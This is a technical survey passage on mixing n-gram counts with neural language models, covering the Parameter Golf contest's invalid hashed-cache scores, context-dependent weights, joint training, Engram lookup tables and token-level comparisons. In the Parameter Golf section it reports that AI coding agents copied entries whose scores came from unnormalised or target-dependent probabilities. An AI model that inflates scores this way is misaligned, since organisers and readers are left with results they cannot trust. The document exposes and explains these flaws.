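This happened on a large scale in Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in March and April 2026. Participants had ten minutes on eight processors to train a language model, and the code and compressed weights together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was bits per byte on a fixed set of web text. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244 and the best verified entry by the deadline scored 1.058.

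Caches suited the rules because they start empty and take up almost none of the 16 megabytes. In late March, participants began to report very low scores with them. anthony-maio, in *Record*, reported 0.9642 using counts of two- to seven-token sequences, which the program updated only after scoring. abaybektursun reported 0.3779. By 27 March, the contest's list of entries, *Pull requests* (2026), included claims of 0.0881 and 0.00000035. At the lower rate, a gigabyte of text would fit into 44 bytes. That entry's title mentions a "full-rescore" n-gram model, which suggests that the program scored the text again after counting it.

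Updating in the right order did not make the other scores valid, because the caches also relied on hashing. A hash function assigns any sequence of tokens to one of a fixed number of buckets, and the program keeps a single count for each bucket. One set of buckets counts contexts, and another counts each context together with the token that followed. Dividing the second count by the first gives the estimated probability of that token. When different sequences fall into the same bucket (a collision), the program combines their counts.

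Suppose the program has scored 40 million tokens and each set has 4 million buckets. Every token adds one count to each set, so the average bucket holds ten. If the sequences were spread evenly, the program would find about ten counts for the current context and about ten for that context followed by any given token. The estimate for the actual token would be close to 1. The estimates for all the other tokens would be too, but a program that looks up only the actual token never computes them. Real sequences are spread less evenly, but adding similar amounts to both counts still raises a low estimate.

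One of abaybektursun's findings points to the same problem. Smaller hash tables could improve the score because their extra collisions helped counts reach the minimum that the cache required. A smaller table holds less information about the text, so it should generally make a valid score worse.

### The extreme case

Many entries used a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, which averaged about 2.4 bytes each. Suppose collisions are so common that the cache gives every one of the 1,024 tokens a probability of 1, and the program mixes it with the network at λ = 0.5. The actual token then gets

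$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The loss is at most 1 bit per token, or about 0.42 bits per byte, even if the network is useless. The cache contains no information either, since it treats every token alike.

These "probabilities" sum to 0.5 + 512 = 512.5 over the vocabulary. Dividing by that total gives the actual token a probability between 1/1,025 and 1/512.5, so the loss becomes 9 to 10 bits per token, or roughly 4 bits per byte.

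The result depends on where the program normalises. If it normalises the cache before mixing, the cache gives each token a probability of 1/1,024. Such a cache would still be worthless, but the mixture's loss could exceed the network's by at most 1 bit per token, or 0.42 bits per byte, which is the usual limit for a linear mixture at this weight.

### The correction and the ruling

Some participants recognised the problem. Idan3011's *Normalized N-gram + Bayesian First-Match (val_bpb 0.3922)* described how collisions inflate the estimates and claimed to have normalised the scores over all 1,024 tokens. The entry blended the network and the counts at a fixed weight of 0.5, which caps the loss at 1 bit per token in the extreme case where the counts give every correct token a score of 1. It scored 0.3922 bits per byte, or about 0.94 bits per token, just under that cap.

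AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, found an error in the denominator. The program had divided each token's count by the count for the context, plus a constant. Because of collisions, the counts for all 1,024 tokens can add up to far more than the count for the context, so the results did not sum to one. After rerunning the program with the correct total in the denominator, AnirudhRahul reported a score of 1.5134, worse than the network alone, and retracted the earlier claim. Participants measured both scores themselves.

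The corrected score shows that this cache did harm at a weight of 0.5. A valid mixture at that weight can be at most 0.42 bits per byte worse than the network, so the network alone must have scored at least about 1.10. If it scored around 1.12, like another participant's network without a cache, the counts had half the weight but contributed almost nothing. But the weight of 0.5 was originally chosen using inflated scores. A weight refitted to valid scores would probably have been much smaller, and a weight of zero would have restored the network's own result. A table with fewer collisions might also have supplied better counts. The rerun therefore does not show that properly normalised caches are useless.

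Maio recalls in *Return to the Competition* that the organisers retroactively banned n-gram caching on 27 March, which put the 0.9642 entry at risk. Two days earlier, an organiser had told another participant that they liked the idea of a 5-gram cache. An organiser who disallowed another entry objected more narrowly that hashed caches did not renormalise the network's distribution correctly and used the target token to decide how to mix the probabilities. If the mixing weight depends on the target token, the probabilities can also sum to more than one, because each token can receive the weight that gives it the highest probability.

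OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes how invalid methods spread, though it does not mention n-gram caches. Most participants used AI coding agents, and when entries outside the guidelines scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied them. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, more than the organisers could inspect by hand.

### What remained after the ban

Later entries still used n-gram methods. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* lists one that used earlier tokens to adjust the network's predictions and improved on its predecessor. That entry also changed a setting of the training algorithm, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the n-grams.

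Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared entries that used a technique with entries that did not. Among the 429 entries scoring below 1.10, those with n-gram backoff scored 0.080 bits per byte better on average, a larger difference than for any other technique. They take this as evidence that n-grams improved even competitive entries, but warn that the comparison is observational.

Another reason for caution is that participants reported most of the scores themselves. The study excluded only scores below 0.9 as suspect, so entries like the one that claimed 0.9642 could remain. Every entry without backoff in this comparison scored below 1.10, so those with backoff must have averaged below 1.02. That average is better than the best verified score, 1.058, so the advantage must depend heavily on unverified scores.

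A related group of entries mixed the network with prediction by partial matching (PPM), a compression method that these entries used to predict one byte at a time. The network predicts whole tokens, so participants had to convert its token probabilities into byte probabilities. Many spread each token's loss evenly over its bytes. leon2k2k2k argues in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution* that this even split, not PPM itself, produced the apparent gain.

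For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "ab" and "cd", and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. Spreading a token's loss of one bit evenly over its two bytes gives each byte half a bit, or a probability of 0.71. The possible first bytes, "a" and "c", then have probabilities that add up to 1.41 instead of 1. The correct probabilities are 0.5 for "a" and, once "a" has appeared, 1 for "b".

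Mixing these spread values equally with a byte model whose predictions are exactly correct gives the token "ab" 0.604 for its first byte and 0.854 for its second, which multiply to 0.515. The token "cd" gets the same. Both tokens seem to have become more probable, although the byte model contains no information that the network lacked. If the network's byte probabilities had been correct, the mixture would have stayed at 0.5. In leon2k2k2k's comparison, replacing the spread values with correct ones could turn the gain from PPM into a loss.

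## Weights that depend on context, and training the two together

A fixed weight gives the n-gram model the same share of every prediction, whether the current phrase appears in the corpus a thousand times or not at all. The weight can instead depend on the context, written λ(c).

Suppose that the n-gram counts always give the actual next token twice the network's probability in half of all contexts, and half the network's probability in the rest. The best fixed weight on the counts is 0.5, which gains 0.059 nats per token over the network alone. A weight of 1 in the first group of contexts and 0 in the second gains 0.347 nats, almost six times as much. Real contexts are much harder to tell apart, and the program has to choose the weight before it knows the next token.

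### What the weight may use

The weight may depend on anything the program can compute from earlier tokens. Obvious inputs include the length of the longest match in the corpus, how many times that match occurs, and how many different tokens follow it. *Infini-gram*'s random forest used match lengths and counts. The weight can also depend on how confident each model is, or on the network's hidden state, the vector from which the network computes its prediction.

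All these clues are the same for every candidate token in a given context, so every candidate gets the same weight and the mixture's probabilities still add up to one. A weight that depends on the actual next token no longer guarantees this. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the counts give them 0.1 and 0.9. If the program always uses whichever model gave the actual token the higher probability, it reports 0.9 whichever token comes next, and the two "probabilities" add up to 1.8. Such an oracle weight can show how much room there is to improve the weights, but its score is not that of a usable model.

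### Weights set by backoff level

*Investigation of Back-off Based Interpolation Between Recurrent Neural Network and N-gram Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2015) gave each backoff level its own weight. A word's level is the number of words in the longest stretch of text ending at that word that the n-gram model contains. If the model contains "on Tuesday" but not "party on Tuesday", the level for "Tuesday" after "party on" is 2.

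Because the level depends on the candidate word, different candidates in the same context can get different weights. Suppose the model contains "party on Friday" and "party on Monday" but only "on Tuesday", and that level 3 has a weight of 0.5 and level 2 a weight of 0.4. After "party on", "Friday" and "Monday" then get a weight of 0.5, and "Tuesday" gets 0.4.

| Candidate | Level | Counts | Network | Mixed by level | Mixed after rescaling |
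|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Monday | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues tried two corrections. One divides every mixed value by the total, here 1.02. That total changes with the weights, so they could not use EM and had to fit the weights by gradient descent. The other rescales the network's probabilities within each level so that their sum matches that of the count-based probabilities. In the example, the network's 0.3 and 0.3 for "Friday" and "Monday" become 0.4 and 0.4, and its 0.4 for "Tuesday" becomes 0.2. EM can then fit each level's weight separately. But the counts alone determine each level's total probability, so "Tuesday" stays at 0.2 whatever probability the network originally assigns it.

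They tested both corrections on Penn Treebank text, with a 5-gram model and a recurrent network trained on the same 860,000 words. A fixed weight gave a perplexity of 118.3, compared with 150.8 for the network alone. Dividing by the total gave 117.8. The table shows results for the rescaled version and for a further mixture of that version with the original network.

| Level | Test words | Weight on counts | Fixed weight | Rescaled | Rescaled, plus network |
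|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,594 | 0.25 | 4,697.6 | 5,472.1 | 5,230.7 |
| 2 | 33,646 | 0.40 | 161.6 | 170.0 | 167.8 |
| 3 | 19,655 | 0.50 | 26.9 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 9,502 | 0.55 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 4,033 | 0.55 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| All | 82,430 | | 118.3 | 117.6 | 117.0 |

The fitted weights rise with the level, as expected, since longer matches are better evidence. Yet the best version gains only 0.011 nats over the fixed weight, which had gained 0.243 nats over the network. Predictions improved at levels 3 to 5 but got worse at levels 1 and 2, which cover 60% of the test words. The losses at those two levels come from letting the counts divide the probability between levels. Chen and colleagues also report small, consistent reductions in word error rate.

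### A small gating network

A gating network is a separate network that computes the weight. Bakhtin, Szlam and colleagues (2018), in *Lightweight Adaptive Mixture of Neural and N-gram Language Models*, trained one with at most 2,572 parameters and left both language models unchanged. Its full set of inputs has 15 numbers: five backoff weights and five discounted probabilities from inside the 5-gram model, the logarithm of the word's position in the sentence, and the highest probability and the entropy of each model's distribution.

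They trained the gate only on held-out text, which keeps it from giving too much weight to the n-gram counts. The gate is so small that 6,000 sentences were enough to train it for the One Billion Word Benchmark. They also tried a gate that used the LSTM's hidden state as input, following Neubig and Dyer.

| Model | *Wall Street Journal* | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 113.23 | 66.96 |
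| LSTM | 71.39 | 33.01 |
| Fixed weight | 67.44 | 29.80 |
| Gate using the LSTM's hidden state | 67.01 | 29.72 |
| Gate using 5-gram values and position | 67.11 | 28.88 |
| Gate using all 15 inputs | 66.75 | 28.70 |

On the One Billion Word test, the full gate gained 0.038 nats over the fixed weight, more than a third of the 0.102 nats that the fixed weight had gained over the LSTM. On the *Wall Street Journal*, the full gate gained only 0.010 nats over the fixed weight. The type of gate mattered more than the extra inputs. With the full set of inputs, validation perplexity was 30.75 for a linear gate and 29.85 for a small LSTM gate.

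The discounted probabilities may be a problem because, in the paper's notation, each one belongs to a particular next word. If Bakhtin and colleagues used the values for the actual next word, the weight depended on the word being predicted, and the reported perplexities are not those of a valid mixture. The paper also writes the weight as a function of the context alone, so they may have computed these inputs differently. A gate given the actual next word would probably have gained more than 0.038 nats, but the description doesn't make clear which inputs they used.

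The gate that used the hidden state has no such problem, but it improved on the fixed weight by only 0.003 nats on One Billion Word and 0.006 on the *Wall Street Journal*. Bakhtin and colleagues plausibly suggest that the hidden state may have lost the information needed to choose between the models, and that a gate with 1,024 inputs needs more training text. In the unambiguous results so far, a context-dependent weight improves on a fixed one by about 0.01 nats or less when both models have learned from the same text.

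### One output layer for words and counts

A researcher can also train the network with the counts already included. Mixing the two after training only tests whether the network's predictions lack something that the counts supply. Joint training lets the network adapt to the counts, so it might rely on them for common phrases and use its capacity for harder predictions. A jointly trained model that beat the same network and counts mixed after separate training would be good evidence of this.

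Neubig and Dyer made that comparison. An ordinary language model ends in a softmax, a function that turns one score per vocabulary word into probabilities. Their hybrid has additional scores for count-based distributions, and a single softmax covers all of them. The probability of a word is then

$$P(w \mid c) = \lambda_w(c) + \sum_k \lambda_k(c)\,P_k(w \mid c)$$

where λ_w is the network's own output for the word and λ_k is the weight on the *k*-th count-based distribution. Suppose the softmax gives 0.3 to "Friday", 0.2 to "Monday", 0.1 to "Tuesday" and 0.4 to a single count-based distribution, which in turn gives the three words 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The final probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

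They first tried a version in which the network only sets weights on n-gram distributions of different lengths and doesn't predict words itself. With unsmoothed counts, it reached a perplexity of 142.6 on Penn Treebank, close to the 140.8 of Kneser-Ney smoothing. With Kneser-Ney distributions, it reached 135.2. Learned weights can therefore replace most of a carefully designed smoothing formula, although this version is still far behind an LSTM that predicts words.

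The second test set in the results below is ASPEC, a collection of scientific writing.

| Model | Penn Treebank | ASPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 140.8 | 156.5 |
| Learned weights on n-gram distributions | 135.2 | 149.1 |
| LSTM | 105.9 | 116.9 |
| Hybrid without block dropout | 108.4 | 130.4 |
| Hybrid with block dropout | 95.3 | 104.5 |

Without block dropout, the hybrid did worse than the plain LSTM, even though it could have matched the LSTM exactly by giving the counts no weight. It also had a higher error on its training text, so overfitting was not the cause. Neubig and Dyer explain that the counts already predict well when training starts, while the network's word outputs are still useless. The hybrid soon learns to put nearly all its weight on the counts, and the word outputs hardly improve after that.

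The mathematics of the softmax bears this out. For each training word, the signal that raises the word's own score is proportional to

$$\lambda_w\left(\frac{1}{P(w)}-1\right)$$

In an ordinary network λ_w and P(w) are the same, so the training signal is 1 − P(w). If the network assigns the right word a probability of only 0.001, the signal is 0.999, almost its maximum. In the hybrid, the counts might raise the total probability of that word to 0.2. The signal then falls to 0.004, about 250 times weaker, even though the network's output is no better.

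Block dropout switches off all the count-based distributions for a random half of the training examples and rescales the remaining outputs to sum to one. On those examples, the network has to predict words on its own and gets the full training signal. This lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank from 108.4 to 95.3, and the hybrid's advantage over the plain LSTM was about 10%.

But Neubig and Dyer got equally good results when they trained the LSTM separately and mixed it with the same counts at a fixed weight. They then repeated the comparison with counts from larger corpora, still training the networks only on Penn Treebank.

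| Source of counts | Fixed weights | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| *Wall Street Journal* added (38.6 million words) | 70.5 | 68.3 |
| Gigaword news added (1.76 billion words) | 65.8 | 63.5 |

When the counts came from the network's own training text, joint training worked no better than mixing afterwards. If joint training helps by sparing the network from learning local statistics, it should have been especially useful here, because the LSTM had only a single layer of 200 units. Block dropout may have hidden some of the effect, since half the time it forces the network to learn statistics that the counts could have supplied. Still, Magnusson and colleagues also found no further benefit when they trained a much larger transformer as part of a linear mixture.

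Joint training did better once the counts came from several corpora, reducing perplexity by about 3% compared with fixed weights. Neubig and Dyer attribute this to the diversity of the text, because some corpora suit the test material better than others and a learned weight can favour them where appropriate. Adding the extra text lowered perplexity far more, from 95.1 to 65.8 under fixed weights. Training the network on the added *Wall Street Journal* text worked slightly better than adding counts from it, but counts worked better for Gigaword, which is less like the test text.

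### N-gram features inside the softmax

An earlier design combined the two sources before the softmax. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Strategies for Training Large Scale Neural Network Language Models*, added direct connections from the last two words to the output of a recurrent network. Each candidate word's score is the network's score plus two learned weights, one for the pair the word forms with the previous word and one for the triple it forms with the previous two. These weights form a maximum-entropy model, and training adjusts them together with the network. Training fits the weights to the same short sequences that an n-gram model counts.

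The vocabulary had 84,000 words, far too many to store a separate weight for every possible triple, so the program hashed the sequences into an array of fixed size. Collisions make different sequences share a weight, but the softmax still produces a valid distribution, which the hashed caches in Parameter Golf did not. The table gives perplexity on broadcast news for a network with 80 hidden units, before and after mixing with a separate 4-gram model, which alone had a perplexity of 140.

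| Size of the weight array | Joint model | Mixed with the 4-gram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | 127 |
| 1 million | 176 | 126 |
| 10 million | 160 | 125 |
| 100 million | 136 | 118 |
| 1 billion | 123 | 113 |

With the largest array, the joint model alone did better than the plain network mixed with the 4-gram. The gain from adding the 4-gram afterwards fell from 0.365 to 0.085 nats, because the joint model already had most of what the 4-gram supplied. A plain network needed 320 hidden units to reach the same 113 with the 4-gram. In speech recognition, a joint model with 40 units had a word error rate of 12.42%, almost equal to the 12.38% of a plain network with 320.

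The n-gram weights thus served in place of a larger hidden layer. This saves computation, since looking up two weights takes about as much computation as two extra hidden units, but it adds many parameters. The 80-unit network has roughly 13 million parameters and the array has up to a billion, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the network used its own capacity better or the added parameters account for the whole improvement. Mikolov and colleagues say that training the two parts together was important, but they give no figures for the same parts trained separately.

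### Learning what the counts leave over

Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *N-gram Is Back*, used actual n-gram probabilities in a similar position. They trained a transformer to correct a finished 5-gram model, an approach they call residual learning. If φ_w is the transformer's score for word *w*, then

$$P(w \mid c) \propto e^{\phi_w(c)}\,P_{\text{count}}(w \mid c)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α controls the influence of the counts, and Li and colleagues tuned it on validation text. The method is a form of log-linear interpolation, except that the network is trained in combination with the counts. If the 5-gram model already gives a word a high probability, the network has little error left to correct, so most of the training signal comes from words that the 5-gram model predicts badly.

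The design also avoids the failure that Neubig and Dyer had to fix with block dropout. The training signal on the correct word's score is always 1 − P(w), where P(w) is the combined probability. In the earlier example, where the counts raise a word's probability to 0.2, the network would receive a signal of 0.8 instead of 0.004.

Li and colleagues trained two transformers on WikiText-103, each with and without the 5-gram model. With it, test perplexity fell from 18.9 to 18.2 for a transformer with 247 million parameters, and from 22.2 to 21.3 for a GPT-2 design trained from scratch. These gains of 0.038 and 0.041 nats are more than three times the 0.011 that Khandelwal and colleagues got on the same corpus by mixing short n-grams into an already trained transformer with 247 million parameters. The 5-gram model alone had a perplexity of 116.4.

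This is the most encouraging result so far for the idea that counts can free a network to learn other things, but Li and colleagues don't report the control that would confirm it, a log-linear mixture of separately trained models. Some or all of the extra gain may therefore come from multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. Their linear baseline doesn't help much either. Its perplexity was 60.2, far worse than the transformer's 22.2, and they don't report the weight it gave the counts. A small enough weight would have kept the perplexity at almost exactly 22.2. If the baseline mixed two finished models, the counts probably had more than half the weight.

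One of their translation experiments separates the effect of using counts in training from the effect of using them in prediction. BLEU scores a translation out of 100 by its overlap with reference translations. Averaged over four language pairs, a standard transformer scored 33.32, and one trained with a 5-gram model of the target language scored 33.79. In a third version, α fell steadily to zero over the first 10,000 training steps. That version scored 33.97 although its final predictions used no counts, so any benefit must have come from the effect of the counts on early training. The differences are small, however, and on a larger translation data set the 5-gram model added only 0.15 points.

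Li and colleagues also used a different 5-gram model for each of five domains, including law and medicine, with a single transformer trained on all of them. Average perplexity fell from 40.86 to 35.28, close to the 34.44 they obtained by fine-tuning a separate transformer for each domain. On legal text, the combined model reached 8.93, compared with 9.43 for fine-tuning. The transformer had already trained with all five 5-gram models, although Li and colleagues present this as adaptation without retraining. The choice of 5-gram model also identifies the domain, which the plain transformer had to infer from the text.

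### N-gram tables in large transformers

Recent large models use n-grams to look up learned vectors. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe one such design, Engram, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position it works as follows:

1. The program converts recent tokens to a standard form, for instance by ignoring capital letters.
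2. It takes the sequences of the last two and last three tokens and uses eight hash functions for each length to find entries in large tables. Two phrases may collide under one hash function but are unlikely to do so under all eight.
3. It joins the vectors stored there and compares the result with the network's hidden state. This gives a gate between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the retrieved vectors do not fit the context.
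4. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds it to the hidden state, and the remaining layers carry on from there.

The gate has a role similar to that of λ(c), but inside the network. Training sets the vectors in the tables along with the network's other parameters, so they don't have to represent how often anything followed a phrase. After "Princess of Wales", for example, the table can supply a representation of the person, which the network would otherwise have to build over several layers.

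Adding tables to a network also adds parameters, so a fair comparison has to remove the same number elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues did this with mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Their baseline had 72 experts. The Engram version had 55 and used the freed parameters for tables, which held 5.7 billion parameters. Both models had 26.7 billion total parameters, used 3.8 billion for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

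| Measure | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, in nats | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| Loss on the Pile, in nats | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The loss fell by 0.010 to 0.012 nats, which lowered perplexity by about 1%. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues varied the split and got the best loss when tables took 20–25% of the parameters not in use for a given token. Larger shares did worse, and at about 60% the advantage over using experts alone disappeared. Some parameters are therefore better used for tables than for more experts, but tables can't replace the computation that experts perform.

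Cheng and colleagues argue that with the tables, the early layers don't have to reconstruct familiar phrases. The benchmark results fit this, since reasoning improved more than factual recall. Their measurements inside the network fit it too, since the representations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the baseline. They also compared the models at equal loss, using an earlier checkpoint of the Engram model. After both models had the same additional training on long texts, the Engram model found 97.0% of the items when several were hidden in a long document, against 84.2% for the baseline, though it was slightly worse at finding a single item. Looking up two or three recent tokens can't locate something thousands of tokens back, so the improvement is reasonable evidence that the rest of the network had changed.

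The size of the advantage is less certain. All runs in the allocation experiments used the same training settings, which may suit one kind of model better than the other. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) notes that no published work has measured how much network a learned n-gram table replaces while tuning the learning rate for both kinds of model at every size. In one case it cites, tables added to a pretrained network brought no gain at the network's own learning rate, and the researchers trained them at fifty times that rate.

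Developers have nevertheless adopted the method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables, which cover sequences of two to four tokens. Cheng and colleagues had found four-token sequences slightly unhelpful in a table of 1.6 billion parameters but thought they might help in a larger one. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes hashed n-gram vectors with a similar gate, and *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes adding such vectors at the input layer instead of deeper in the network.

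It is hard to infer what an ordinary network lacks from a model trained jointly with tables. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed the tables' output in the finished Engram model, it kept 93% of its score on a reading test but only 29% on TriviaQA, a drop from 50.7 points to about 15. They conclude that the tables are the model's main store of factual knowledge, while warning that removing a component the network has trained with can disrupt the rest. The baseline, which never had tables, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, so it must have stored most of the same facts in its ordinary parameters. The Engram model depends on its tables because training put those facts there, and a network without tables need not lack them.

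## Which tokens each model predicts better

Perplexity is an average over a whole text, so a fall in perplexity does not show which tokens became easier to predict. The n-gram counts might slightly improve the prediction of every common word, or they might help with only a few dozen names to which the neural network gave almost no probability. Comparing the models token by token distinguishes these cases. This takes little extra work because scoring a linear mixture already requires both models' probabilities for each actual token.

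### Win rate and share of the gain

The comparison has four steps:

1. Run both models over held-out text with the same tokenizer, and record the log-probability that each gives to every actual token.
2. Sort the tokens into groups by a property chosen before looking at the results, such as how often the word occurs in the training text.
3. Set λ on separate text and calculate each token's gain, ln(1 + λ(r − 1)).
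4. For each group, report the number of tokens, the win rate and the share of the total gain.

The win rate is the percentage of tokens to which the n-gram model gives a higher probability than the neural network does. A group's share is the total gain on its tokens divided by the total gain on the whole text. If mixing the models makes predictions worse for a group, its share is negative, and the shares of other groups can then exceed 100%.

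Win rate and share can support opposite conclusions, as in this invented text of 1,000 tokens. The network's lead is its average log-probability minus the n-gram model's.

| Group | Tokens | Win rate of the counts | Ratio when they win | Ratio when they lose | Network's lead, in nats | Share of the gain at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 600 | 60% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | −8% |
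| Less common words | 300 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −26% |
| Rare words | 100 | 20% | 50 | 0.01 | 2.90 | 134% |

The n-gram counts predict most common words better than the network does, yet mixing the two models makes predictions for common words slightly worse overall. All of the gain from mixing comes from rare words, even though the counts usually predict those far worse than the network. When the counts give the correct word 1.3 times the network's probability, mixing lowers the loss by only 0.03 nats, but when they give it 50 times the probability, the loss falls by 1.77 nats. Even when they give it a hundredth of the network's probability, the loss rises by no more than 0.10 nats. The counts would therefore look useless for rare words if judged only by how often they beat the network, or only by the size of the network's lead.

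The share is also the less stable of the two measures because so few tokens determine it. If this text had happened to contain 15 of the favourable rare words instead of 20, the total gain would have fallen by almost half. Repeating the calculation on random samples of whole documents reasonably estimates this uncertainty. Sampling single tokens understates it, because a name that the network predicts badly once is likely to recur in the same document.

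It also matters whether the property belongs to the context or to the actual token. Interpolating with another model can't improve a network that has the true next-token probabilities, either overall or within any group defined by the context alone. A reliable gain after long matches, for instance, shows that some of the network's probabilities there are wrong.

Groups defined by the actual token give no such guarantee. In a training text of 890,000 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, about the size of the Penn Treebank, a word that occurs ten times has a relative frequency of 1 in 89,000. A model that gives every word a probability of 1 in 10,000 assigns that word almost nine times the probability that word frequencies do, although it uses no information about the text. It gives too much probability to rare words and too little to common ones. A model can therefore do well on rare words either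 because it predicts where they occur or because it gives them too much probability everywhere.

### Rare words

Studies disagree about which model predicts rare words better. Neubig and Dyer calculated perplexity separately for test words that had appeared at most 10, 100 or 1,000 times in the training text. Their LSTM had the lower perplexity over all words, but the n-gram model tended to do better on the low-frequency words.

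They confirmed an observation by Chen, Grangier and Auli (2015). *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* divided the vocabulary into frequency bands, starting with the 4,000 most frequent words and then the next 16,000. Neural models matched or beat the Kneser-Ney model on frequent words, but the Kneser-Ney model was very competitive on rare ones, "contrary to the common belief that neural models are better on infrequent words."

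The result for rare words also depended on the network's output layer. One design, which gave frequent words more parameters at the expense of rare words, predicted frequent words very well and rare words badly. Hierarchical softmax, which predicts a group of words and then a word within it, was the best neural design for rare words. Chen, Grangier and Auli attribute this to its speed, which allowed more passes through the training text, so the network trained on each rare word several times. The n-gram model's advantage on rare words was therefore partly due to networks that had not trained for long enough.

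Jozefowicz and colleagues found the opposite on the One Billion Word Benchmark. They sorted the held-out words by frequency into 25 groups of equal size and compared their best LSTM with the Kneser-Ney 5-gram model. The LSTM did better in every group, and its lead was largest on rare words. They took this as a sign that such networks might do even better in languages with more rare words.

The amount of training text probably explains much of the disagreement. Neubig and Dyer's Penn Treebank networks had a single small layer and learned from 890,000 words, whereas this LSTM had about a billion parameters and learned from 0.8 billion words. At the same rate, a word that occurs ten times in the smaller corpus would occur about 9,000 times in the larger one, often enough for a network to learn a good deal about it. This explanation is incomplete because the studies also differ in vocabulary,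 and the larger benchmark has many words that are rare even in 0.8 billion.

Bakhtin and colleagues used an LSTM of the same design on the same benchmark and also found that its lead over the 5-gram model grew as words became rarer. They also measured how much mixing the two models with a fixed weight improved on the LSTM alone in each frequency group. The improvement was largest on the rarest words, where the 5-gram model was furthest behind. Because the groups contained equal numbers of tokens, the rarest words also accounted for the largest share of the total gain. As the invented text above shows, both findings can hold because the 5-gram model is usually poor on rare words but can predict them well when, occasionally, the training text contains the exact phrase.

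Bakhtin and colleagues examined sentences in which the 5-gram model did much better than the LSTM. The vast majority of these contexts contained long proper nouns. In one, "Winner" follows "Senator George H.", and in another, "Administration" follows "the National Archives and Records". Other contexts repeated phrases from the training text word for word. The researchers call these essentially memorisation tasks, for which an n-gram model is better equipped.

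The numbers support this description less strongly than the examples do. Among words to which the 5-gram model gave a probability more than 0.5 above the LSTM's, only 23% began with a capital letter, compared with 13% of all words. A comparison with words on which the LSTM was ahead by as much would be more useful, because names might be unusually common among those too.

The difference in probability also predicts the gain poorly. A token to which the two models give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.44 passes the test with a ratio of only 2.2, but one with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.0001 fails despite a ratio of 2,000. The selection could therefore have missed many of the tokens that contributed most.

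### Characters and distance

Models that predict single characters make it easier to see how much of the preceding text each model can use. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, compared LSTMs with n-gram models on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. Their longest n-gram model used the previous 20 characters, with Kneser-Ney smoothing. On the novel, its loss was 1.195 nats per character, compared with 1.082 for a three-layer LSTM. On the code, its loss was 0.889, compared with 0.840 for a two-layer LSTM. The n-gram model took up three gigabytes, and the largest network about 11 megabytes.

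The n-gram model stopped improving on the novel at about seven characters of context, but its loss on the code fell from 0.982 with seven characters to 0.889 with 20, presumably because programmers repeat longer strings exactly.

Karpathy and colleagues counted a prediction as an error if the model gave the actual character a probability below 0.5. The LSTM, the n-gram model and a simple feedforward network shared most of their errors, although each also made some of its own. They then averaged each model's probability for every character in the alphabet. In the code, the LSTM had a large advantage on the spaces and brackets that give a C program its structure. In the novel, it had a clear advantage on the line break, which comes about every 70 characters. To predict a line break, a model has to track its position in the line, and 20 characters of context are too few for that.

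Closing braces show most directly how distance affects each model's predictions. In C, an opening brace starts a block of code and a closing brace ends it, tens or hundreds of characters later. Karpathy and colleagues grouped closing braces by their distance from the matching opening brace. When that distance was at most 20 characters, the LSTM did only slightly better than the n-gram model. Beyond 20 characters, the n-gram model's average probability stayed roughly constant, as expected of a model whose context doesn't reach the opening brace. The LSTM's advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

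Grouping the predictions by distance from the relevant character tests whether the LSTM was merely better at punctuation. The two models were nearly equal when that character was in both models' context. If the LSTM had merely been better at punctuation, its advantage should have been similar at every distance.

The LSTMs had trouble with repeated names. When a name such as Mary appeared twice in a sentence and the LSTM failed to predict its letters the first time, it almost always failed in the same places the second time, whereas a cache could have copied the name. Transformers are better at such copying, so we can infer little about recent networks from this weakness.

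Results on the effect of a token's position are mixed. Bakhtin and colleagues found that n-gram models did worse late in long sentences, where an LSTM has more context to draw on. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) mixed a similarity-based memory into a transformer and found no significant correlation between the memory's contribution and a token's position in the transformer's window. That memory searches with the transformer's own vectors, so any benefit from a longer context applies to both parts of the mixture.

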